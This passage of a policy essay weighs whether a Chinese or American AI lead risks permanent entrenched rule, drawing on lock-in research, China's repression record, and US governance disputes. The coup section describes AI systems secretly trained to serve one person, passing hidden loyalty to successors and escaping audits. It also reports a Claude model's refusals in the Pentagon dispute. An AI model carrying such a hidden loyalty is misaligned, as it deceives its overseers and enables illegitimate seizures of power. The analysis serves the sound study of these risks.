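*AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes two ways to overthrow a government from within. In the first, the government's essential supporters, such as the army, launch the rebellion or allow it to go ahead. Obedient machines in these roles would make this impossible. In the second, rebels win even though the government's supporters resist them throughout. This could still happen in principle, but the rebels would have to defeat an army of machines that the regime could keep enlarging.

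Strikes would also lose their force. Today a general strike can stop a country's trains and power stations. If machines ran the trains and power stations, people could harm the regime only by attacking it, and the regime could watch for attacks.

Using AI to watch everyone would have been far too expensive in 2022. By one estimate, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour that year. A separate AI watcher for each person, running day and night, would have cost about $88,000 a year. For eight billion people, that would have come to about $700 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade of this would bring the cost per person to between $300 and $15,000 a year.

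The paper questions whether a dominant regime would need to watch people so closely. The regime would mainly have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or founding a space colony beyond its reach.

Caplan thought that better surveillance would do little by itself to make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan saw a greater danger to such a regime in hidden sceptics inside the party, who might rise to the top. By this reasoning, the permanence of China's regime depends less on its present surveillance of citizens than on whether the party could screen its own officials perfectly or do without them. Caplan expected brain scans or genetic tests to do the screening. AI could instead allow the party to do without most officials.

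Rulers might eventually be able to stay in power without frightening anyone. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents or governments may be able to choose the preferences of biological children too. Minds designed to admire the regime would not want to overthrow it. Such a world would have less terror than Stalin's Soviet Union, but it would also lose the disagreement between generations that has often changed moral views.

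### Outlasting rivals and disasters

A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours to demoralise its officials. It could stop innovating without falling behind anyone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider natural disasters a small threat to such a regime. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural disasters will cause human extinction or a collapse without recovery this century. Pandemics would not affect machines. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their global damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until it cleared.

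The paper expresses especially high confidence that a stable civilisation on Earth could last for millions of years, since it could survive that long even if it stagnated completely. The paper expresses less confidence about trillions of years, which would require space travel and could bring the civilisation into contact with powerful aliens.

A regime that faced a constant risk of falling would have to keep that risk below about one in 1.4 million a year to have even a 50 percent chance of lasting a million years. No government has come close to this, but a new one would not have to achieve it immediately. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure itself for the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on.

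Whether a regime could last forever depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in the first 10 years, 5 percent in the next 20, and 2.5 percent in the next 40, and that it keeps halving as each period doubles in length. The regime's chance of never falling is then about 81 percent. If the risk instead stayed at 10 percent in each of these periods, the regime would still have a 35 percent chance of surviving the first 10,000 years, but it would almost certainly fall eventually.

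### Caplan's estimate

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that "a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next 1000 years" and then "last for a 1000 years or more". He admitted that this "unconditional probability" involved guesswork, and he also gave estimates that assumed particular developments.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
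| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

In Caplan's estimates, the number of countries affects the risk far more than the screening technology does. Lasting totalitarianism is 250 times as likely under a single world state as in a world that keeps its present number of states. The figures also imply that he put the chance of a single world state at no more than about one in five, since a higher chance would raise his overall estimate above 5 percent.

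Caplan's 5 percent covers the danger from any source over a thousand years, so it is not the chance that a Chinese lead in AI ends in permanent tyranny. He expected world government to emerge democratically or not at all, perhaps through the gradual merging of blocs like the European Union, and saw at least a modest chance that it would then turn totalitarian. When Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested that a country might subjugate the world through a breakthrough in AI, Caplan replied that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that the first country could keep its monopoly for long enough. He therefore gave little weight to the route that worries people who argue for racing.

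### Conditions for a permanent regime

All this shows at most that a permanent regime may become feasible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their claims are mostly about feasibility, not likelihood. A particular country's lead can end in permanent rule only if its rulers have controllable AI, no outside rival can intervene, and the rulers want permanence enough to build the necessary institutions.

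A regime would need controllable AI to make itself permanent, and controllable AI also prevents loss of control, so the more likely one of these dangers is, the less likely the other is. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, if alignment failed, the result would more likely be misaligned AI in charge than a return to ordinary politics.

Let *c* be the chance that people can control such AI, *d* the chance that, if they can, one ruler escapes all outside interference, and *w* the chance that this ruler then makes his rule permanent. The chance of a permanent regime is *c* × *d* × *w*. If *c* is 60 percent and the other two are 50 percent each, the result is 15 percent. If *c* is instead 20 percent, the result falls to 5 percent. A person can fear both losing control of AI and a permanent regime, but cannot consistently think that AI is almost impossible to control and that a ruler is very likely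 to use it to govern forever.

The trade-off is looser than the formula suggests. A regime that controlled human-level AI and banned anything stronger could make itself permanent even if nobody had learned to control superintelligence. But it would first have to overcome its rivals, which might require stronger systems. The most dangerous stage would then be the attempt to win a decisive advantage, because the regime would be relying on systems that nobody had shown to be safe. The trade-off also means that research on making AI more obedient reduces the risk of losing control of it but helps a regime that wants to make itself permanent.

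### Objections

Even some people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he described lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case and called his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson criticizes the idea in more detail in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias.

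Hanson observes that people's values change over their lifetimes, so an immortal ruler might not keep the same ones. A dictator who had won everything might grow bored or merciful, or decide to give up power. MacAskill accepts that this could happen but thinks it unlikely. Moral views often improve because critics force people to defend them, and a dictator need never listen to critics. People who gain absolute power are also more likely than most to be cruel or narcissistic. With advanced enough technology, a ruler could even alter his own mind so that he never wanted to change. Hanson's objection shows that a permanent ruler might not stay cruel, but everyone else would depend on him changing and have no way to make him do so.

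Factions may also divide control of AI between them. Several leading Communists competed to succeed Stalin after his death, and having AI would not settle which rival it should obey in a similar contest. Hanson finds it easy to imagine a world in which many immortal powers compete and none takes over. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that rivals might agree on rules, build AI systems to enforce them and give those systems command of the army. No faction would then have to trust the others to keep their word.

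This answers the objection only for factions that have already agreed. Until they agree, each has reason to fear that another will write the instructions, and AI might help a small group carry out a coup. Factional conflict could therefore prevent or delay one man's permanent rule, but it could also end in a permanent oligarchy.

Hanson's objection about drift is that software "consistently rots" even though it can be copied forever, and that the values of firms, cities and nations change greatly as these institutions outlive their members. The testing and resetting described above are meant to prevent such drift in AI systems. Proponents are less certain of this than of their argument about storing data, and they admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. Their last resort is to stop the world from changing, so that old instructions still fit it. Only a regime without serious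 rivals could do that, so the defence against drift is weakest where several great powers survive.

Nuclear weapons would probably prevent any one country from conquering all the others, unless Aschenbrenner is right that a large lead in AI would let one country disarm the rest first. MacAskill expects even a small lead to become decisive, because AI would speed up its own improvement. But he also considers a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that no country can conquer another.

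Such a stalemate would stop any one government from ruling the world permanently, but it might make it easier for a government to rule its own country permanently. Invasion ended Hitler's regime, but nuclear weapons would protect a future dictatorship from invasion. The example of freer countries could still demoralise the dictatorship's officials, but their morale would matter less once machines did their work. Automated research could also help a closed country keep up with its rivals, which North Korea and Albania could not do.

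### A method open to any state or company

The method requires obedient machines and enough power to protect them. It would work equally well for a party secretary, an elected president or a chief executive. MacAskill says the dominant power could be "a country or a company". The book passages Hanson quotes compare the possible reach of private actors with that of the East India Company, which in effect ruled large parts of India. The values preserved could vary just as widely. *AGI and Lock-in* lists democratic decision-making, reverence for a religion and the wishes of a particular group of people as examples of what such an institution might preserve.

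MacAskill's example of successful lock-in is the United States, whose founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the country reached superintelligence first and built AI systems to enforce those values, the founders would have shaped the very distant future. He also suggests that whether the United States or China becomes dominant could affect how good that future is, but he does not say in the essay which would be better.

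A permanent institution could protect freedom, for example by blocking every change except those that people voted for, or by preventing anyone from ever abolishing certain basic rights. People could still correct their mistakes under such a system, which they could not do under a permanent dictator. But an American lead would produce this system only if the people in charge chose to limit their own power when they could entrench it instead.

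A Chinese lead is worse on these grounds only if the CCP is more likely than an American government or company to make itself permanent, or if its permanent rule would be worse. The mechanism alone doesn't establish either claim, so the evidence has to come from how the two countries' rulers have used the power they already have and what might stop them from using much more.

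## What China's record suggests about a world it led

Forecasts of a Chinese-led world usually start from how the CCP treats the people it already rules. The most serious evidence comes from Xinjiang, a region of about 26 million people in far western China. About 45 percent of them are Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim.

### Detention and surveillance in Xinjiang

In 2014, the Chinese government began a campaign against terrorism and "extremism" in Xinjiang, after violent attacks there and in several other parts of China. OHCHR (2022), the United Nations human rights office, found that the campaign led to large-scale arbitrary detention, at least from 2017 to 2019, much of it in what the government called vocational training centres. The office interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in the region, and compared these accounts with government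 papers, leaked police files and satellite images. It found the allegations of torture credible and said the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

Officials treated many ordinary religious practices as signs of extremism, including growing an "abnormal" beard, closing a restaurant during Ramadan and giving a child a Muslim name. Police collected iris scans and facial images, and a police data platform flagged people for reasons such as downloading religious material or speaking to someone abroad. A flag could lead to detention. One person told UN interviewers that a drive that used to take two and a half hours now took nine.

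China rejects these findings. In a 131-page reply, it said they ignored the damage terrorism had done in Xinjiang, according to ASIS's *UN Investigation Finds Human Rights Violations*. The government also points to rising incomes in the region and says no terrorist attack has occurred there since 2016. It did not formally answer OHCHR's 2021 request for data, which makes it harder to establish how widespread the abuses were.

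According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), the camps once held about a million people. Some appear to have closed, but official figures indicate that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison.

The state also runs schemes that move people into new jobs. An official of the World Uyghur Congress, a campaign group, told the UN in September 2026 that the regional plan for 2021 to 2025 projected 13.75 million such transfers, which she called forced labour (ANI, *World Uyghur Congress VP slams China over Uyghur detentions, forced labour*). OHCHR was more cautious in 2022, when it saw signs that the schemes might involve some coercion.

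### Censorship, Hong Kong and COVID-19

Censorship affects everyone in China. AI now does much of the censoring online, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell other companies systems that scan posts and delete banned material within seconds.

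Chinese rules also require AI models to conform to "core socialist values". Under a 2025 national standard, developers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable", and must test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. If such models became the world's main source of information, people outside China would also rely on systems whose developers had deliberately left some answers out.

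Hong Kong shows how quickly the party can close down a freer society. China promised in the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration that the city would keep its way of life for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2020, a year after huge protests, Beijing imposed a national security law. Jimmy Lai, who founded the newspaper Apple Daily, has since received a 20-year sentence for sedition and colluding with foreign forces, according to The Standard's *Appeal hearing set for two former Apple Daily editors jailed for 10*.

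In September 2026 a Hong Kong court gave prison sentences of about five to seven years to three organisers of the annual vigil for people killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The court had ruled that their call for an "end to one-party dictatorship" breached the Chinese constitution, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hong Kong sentences Tiananmen activists to between 5 and 7 years* (2026). In November Joshua Wong, who became famous as a teenage protest leader, received another ten years, as Lau reported in *Hong Kong democracy campaigner Joshua Wong handed another 10 years in jail* (2026).

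Britain and Hong Kong's government disagree about whether China has kept its promise. In its *Response to the Hong Kong Alliance leaders National Security Law verdict* (2026), the British foreign ministry (FCDO) says that punishing peaceful expression undermines China's commitments. The UK Government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026) describes continuing damage to the city's autonomy. The Hong Kong SAR Government's *Govt rejects UK report* (2026) replies that the Sino-British Joint Declaration is essentially about China resuming sovereignty and gives Britain no right to interfere. Britain cannot enforce its reading, and other countries would be in the same position if they made a bargain with a China that dominated the world.

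The early handling of COVID-19 is evidence of a different danger, that officials will hide bad news. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about a SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him a few days later for what they called false statements. The authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January 2020. Li died of the disease in February, and in March China's National Supervisory Commission found that the police had acted improperly.

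The secrecy was partial. Wuhan's health commission announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, which let laboratories abroad start designing tests and vaccines. Still, local officials would have similar reasons to hide a serious AI accident.

### Whether AI can replace the enforcers

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) treats China's record as a guide to what the CCP would do with stronger AI systems. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic argues that powerful AI could let a dictatorship watch and punish people without needing other people to do it.

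Xinjiang gives some idea of how many people such work requires. Besides using cameras and databases, the government sent officials into people's homes. By its own figures, some 1.1 million officials "paired up" with 1.6 million local people, and from early 2018 they spent at least five days every two months in families' homes. At that ratio, visiting all of China's 1.4 billion people would take about 960 million officials, or about 80 million working full time. No government could spare so many. AI that understood what people said on their phones and at home could do part of the job with far fewer people.

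Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese government is developing AI to monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and is already testing it in some cases. The state pays for this because companies have little commercial reason to build good models for such small groups of speakers.

So far, though, AI has mostly helped China's enforcers rather than replaced them. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and concluded that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement, although they expect this need to shrink. Beijing is pushing courts to let AI recommend verdicts and sentences, but police officers still make the arrests. These facts don't refute Anthropic's claim, which is about future systems, but they suggest that the CCP would need robots, or something like them, before it could do without loyal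 people.

### Anthropic's two futures and Ding's reply

Anthropic's military argument depends on how fast armed forces can use new models. Anthropic says China's military, the People's Liberation Army, is already buying AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also says a government with a new capability, such as better autonomous targeting, could deploy it "in weeks, not years". That government's lead would then grow, because AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials.

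Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its own models, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. It argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and disrupted the copying of American models. American systems are 12 to 24 months ahead and underpin the world economy, and Washington has the leverage to draw Beijing into cooperation on governing AI. In the other, Washington has failed to act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers have gained access to infrastructure in most countries, and cheap Chinese data centres give Beijing influence over many poorer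 countries.

The second future looks more like shared power than Chinese domination. In that scenario, China still trails slightly in models, and no other country has lost its independence. Anthropic introduces it in harsher terms, warning in its summary of authoritarian rules for AI and automated repression at scale.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His main objection is about speed. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they spread slowly through economies and armed forces. Electrification changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through dramatic new weapons. Anthropic's reference to "weeks" comes from a discussion of weapons development during the war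 in Ukraine, where Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. China has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. By his measure, China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the armed forces.

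Electricity may be a poor guide, however, if AI systems can do much of the work of adapting organisations to AI. Ding accepts this possibility but gives it little space. His evidence against it is an OpenAI project in which AI wrote all the code for a piece of software and, for a time, the three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up its poor work. One small project is weak evidence of what later systems will need. Ding's history is also less reassuring about repression than about war. Within a few years, the government covered Xinjiang, a sixth of China's territory, with cameras, checkpoints and databases, because it wanted to and nobody there could stop it.

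Ding also objects that Anthropic offers a false choice between two futures. He notes that American and Chinese technology already mix. For example, Perplexity, an American AI company, lets subscribers use the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear to the old American hope that the internet would spread democracy. They observe that the internet did not free China, Russia or Iran, and they see no reason to expect Chinese-style infrastructure to make governments repressive if they are not already authoritarian.

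Yoo and Mueller's point is compatible with a narrower worry about exports. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, and Anthropic says such exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent. Chinese cameras may make a dictator harder to overthrow, but a democracy can buy the same cameras and remain a democracy. A Chinese lead would therefore probably do more damage in countries that are already unfree. In other countries, much would depend on what Beijing tried to impose.

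### What China wants abroad

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave one of the strongest readings of Beijing's aims in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He said the CCP wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies and supply chains. He pointed to its policy of "dual circulation", which he said would make China independent of foreign supplies while making other countries dependent on Chinese ones. Success would give Beijing great power over other governments, but controlling the supply of minerals or chips is still far from ruling the world.

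China's conduct abroad is some evidence that its ambitions are limited. It has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has hundreds of bases and dozens of allies. Since 1949 China has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, all on or near its borders, and its last full-scale war was in 1979. Henry Kissinger, a former American secretary of state, observed that American leaders often feel obliged to spread their institutions, whereas Chinese leaders do not claim that theirs apply elsewhere.

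China's claims closer to home are more aggressive. Beijing considers Taiwan, a democracy of about 23 million people that the CCP has never governed, to be part of China, and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war over it would do damage worldwide. China also claims most of the South China Sea and rejected a 2016 international ruling against those claims. These regional claims do not imply that it wants to govern countries farther away.

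The party does act against critics well beyond its region. About two-thirds of the people OHCHR interviewed said they had suffered intimidation or reprisals, mostly threatening calls or messages. Some said their relatives in Xinjiang had suffered because of what the interviewees had said overseas. A more powerful China could probably silence critics in many more countries without replacing their governments.

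China may also have been restrained because it was weak. In 1895 the United States had a small army and had rarely ventured far from its own continent. Three years later it took the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico from Spain. For most of its modern history China has lacked a navy that could fight far from home, so it would have behaved in much the same way whether it was peaceful or ambitious.

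Cases in which China was already the stronger side are more informative. It settled many land border disputes in Central and Southeast Asia by compromise and often took the smaller share of the territory. This is evidence of restraint, but China also wanted quiet borders at the time, partly because of unrest in Xinjiang and Tibet. And it has pressed weaker neighbours harder in the South China Sea as its navy has grown.

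A China with a large lead therefore seems likely to seek regional dominance, but it is much less certain that it would seek to rule the world. A decisive strategic advantage could change that, because a government able to disarm every rival might do so for its own safety, even if it did not want to spread its system.

### Life under a secure CCP

If China gained lasting control, someone who judges futures by the welfare of everyone in them could still be fairly hopeful. AI could make the world extremely rich and might prevent disasters like the Great Leap Forward, in which Mao's economic policies starved tens of millions of people. Persecuted minorities would be a small part of a vast future population, so their suffering would barely lower average welfare. Rulers whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from protest, so they might allow more personal freedom than people in China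 have now.

The point about minorities is weaker than it looks, since they might be few because the state had assimilated them, which is itself part of the harm. A 2017 directive from the mainly Uyghur area of Hotan barred Uyghur texts and slogans from schools, although the government says it supports bilingual education. A regime that detained people for reasons as slight as a beard or a phone call abroad might also come to fear new groups, which could include digital minds, if such minds exist and can suffer.

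China's recent record gives little support to the expectation that repression would ease. The government says Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since 2016, but the mass detentions came after that. Hong Kong's mass protests had ended by 2020, but its courts were still imposing long sentences six years later. The government might answer that its severity keeps both places calm, but if officials believe that, they will see calm as a reason to continue the repression.

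The records of earlier dictators are not very encouraging either. Stalin had already defeated his main rivals when his police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Mao began the Cultural Revolution in 1966, when no outside force was close to ending Communist rule. Both men still suspected enemies inside the party. AI might remove even that fear if it made a successful plot impossible and everyone knew it. No ruler has ever been that secure, so history doesn't rule out that such a ruler would ease repression.

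Some dictatorships have relaxed their control while they were still strong. Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, ended martial law in 1987 while his party still controlled the army and the legislature. But he faced a growing opposition and depended on American support. Khrushchev and Deng had the example of freer countries when they relaxed control. A China that dominated the world would face much less pressure of this kind. It could withdraw any freedom it did allow, and free speech is worth less to people if it can never change how they are governed.

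It is also unclear how widely the rulers would share the wealth. Growth since the late 1970s has lifted hundreds of millions of people in China out of extreme poverty, and Xi Jinping, China's leader, has promoted "common prosperity", a programme to narrow the gap between rich and poor. But in a 2021 article in the party journal *Qiushi*, he warned against "welfarism" that supports lazy people and said China should avoid excessive guarantees even when it is richer.

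This attitude would matter much more if machines did most of the work and people lived on what the state gave them. Xi's article is weak evidence of what he would do then, because his complaint about idleness would make less sense in a country with few jobs. Generous support would also cost a very rich state little. Fear of unrest gives a government another reason to provide it, but rulers whom nobody could overthrow would lose that reason, so the security that might make them more tolerant could also make them less generous.

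Even if most people lived comfortably, concentrated power could block the moral change that the best futures may require. Many past improvements, such as the abolition of slavery and votes for women, began with unpopular people who were able to argue for them. People today are probably making serious mistakes too, perhaps in how they treat animals. A small group of rulers who allowed no challenge to official values could preserve those mistakes for as long as they stayed in power.

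The loss would be hard to see, because people might live well and never learn what they had missed. It could still be very large if the future is long and many people live in it. How much this counts against a Chinese-led transition depends on the alternative. Free societies give critics more room but do not always listen to them, and the United States also raises animals in factory farms on a vast scale.

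### Institutions, culture and the next leader

These worries are about the CCP's power, and Taiwan is a good reason not to blame Chinese culture for them. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's language and heritage, but it moved from one-party rule to a direct presidential election in 1996 and a peaceful change of ruling party in 2000. In 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. Hong Kong moved in the opposite direction when Beijing changed the city's institutions. Its people kept their culture, but within about a year the organisers of the Tiananmen vigil were in jail. These cases suggest that a China with different institutions could be a very different world power, though two small places cannot prove that China would follow Taiwan's path, especially since Taiwan had American protection.

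Such a change might begin when Xi leaves office. China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi, who was born in 1953, began a third term as party leader in 2022 with no obvious successor. The next leader could loosen the system as Deng did after Mao, or a struggle over the succession could make the party harsher and less predictable.

The timing of transformative AI therefore matters a great deal. If it arrives while Xi is in charge and lets him make his rule permanent, his views on dissent and welfare could shape life for a very long time. If China leads for only a decade or two while its ordinary politics continues, its present record is a much weaker guide. Someone who had studied China in 1970, under Mao, would have correctly predicted little about China in 1990.

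## What the American record suggests about a US-led transition

The harm of a Chinese lead is the difference in value between the future China would shape and the one the United States would shape if it led instead. The worse the American future would be, the smaller that difference. Suppose a free future is worth 100 points and a permanent dictatorship is worth 20, whoever the dictator is. If an American lead always brings freedom and a Chinese lead always brings dictatorship, the difference is 80. If the chance of dictatorship is instead 10 percent under an American lead and 60 percent under a Chinese one, the expected values are 92 and 52, and the difference is 40. If the American chance is 30 percent and the Chinese chance is still 60, the difference falls to 24.

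### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group take over even an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, because these people are likely to control the strongest systems. Coups have been very rare in rich democracies, partly because they need so many people's help.

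A head of state could get around this need by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. He would then no longer depend on American soldiers, who swear an oath to the Constitution and must refuse plainly illegal orders, or on civil servants, who can testify to Congress. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments and developers to build AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup. Such AI might be a better safeguard than people, because nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But a leader planning a coup would want to remove the refusals, and he could justify this by calling them a defect.

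Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. A few people at an AI company could train a system to behave normally while secretly serving one of them. If the armed forces adopted it, it could wait for the right moment to act. It might also pass its loyalty to its successors, because AI systems increasingly help build new ones. The American safeguards against this are government testing, outside auditors, congressional investigations and whistleblowers. But auditors have no reliable way to find a well-hidden loyalty, and as AI takes over research, fewer employees will be in a position to report one.

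A small group could also keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers. This is difficult today because several competing American companies have systems of similar strength. It would become easier if one company pulled far ahead or the government merged the leading projects. Congress and the courts would then have to supervise an executive branch that had far better advice than they did. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent institutions access to the most powerful capabilities.

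All three methods would work in China too, but a Chinese leader would hardly need a coup, since the army, courts and newspapers already answer to the party. An American president would have to defeat several institutions that can resist him, and the attempt would give people some warning.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic over terms that prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three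 days to accept that language. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", which allowed him to bar it from the department's systems.

Hegseth had based his designations of Anthropic on two laws, and the company challenged them in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under one of the laws. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, finding that it resulted from the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's speech.

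Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the appeals court case covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals court therefore did not ask whether Anthropic meant any harm. It also held that the department's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand was a harmless error.

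Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused during a mission. That fear is reasonable, and there is something undemocratic about a private company vetoing an elected government's military decisions.

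But Davidson and colleagues propose defending against coups with AI systems that can refuse orders, and the ruling lets the government exclude a supplier partly because its system refuses. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that a power usually associated with hostile suppliers may now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

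Limiting AI to lawful uses protects people only as well as the law does. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises an essay in which Amodei accepted that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, already forbids mass surveillance. But he worried that AI would create situations the law was not written for, and suggested new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. For example, American agencies can already buy some location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a detailed account of almost everyone's life. Amodei also feared that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones.

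On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

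Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). An American company refused the Pentagon, criticised it in public, won one of two lawsuits and then held a record share sale. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. But Anthropic had plenty of other customers, and a smaller supplier that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. The Pentagon can also always buy from companies that accept its terms.

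### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems hacked outside computers, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation.

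The promises have since become more definite. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each would also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same January date.

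The accord does not make up for missing law. Congress has not passed a broad law regulating AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), though California and some other states have passed narrower ones. The companies will hire the auditors who check them. The controls are also supposed to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which mainly guards against AI that exceeds its instructions. To find a hidden loyalty, an auditor would have to test whose instructions a model follows when its owners' orders conflict with the law.

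On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump also named as members the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

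The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will coordinate the department's AI cases, recommend enforcement priorities and advise on laws that encourage innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies that break the law.

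Both groups may make the government better at dealing with dangerous AI. But neither is independent of the president, so they could do little to stop a president or his senior officials from misusing AI. That job remains with Congress, the courts and the states.

### Who would hold the power

"The United States leads" could mean that elected officials, the security services or company executives control the strongest systems. Elected officials have the best claim to that control, because voters can remove them. In practice, most of it would go to the president, who commands the armed forces and can act within hours, while Congress may take years to pass a law.

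The security services would gain most if the government nationalised the leading companies, which Aschenbrenner expected it to do in some form as AI approached superintelligence. A government project could protect its models better from theft, and public officials would answer for it. It would also be secret, as the atomic bomb project was during the Second World War. Most members of Congress did not know they were approving money for the bomb, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. A secret AI project would face all three dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe. Few outsiders would be able to see what was happening, and no competing company could match it.

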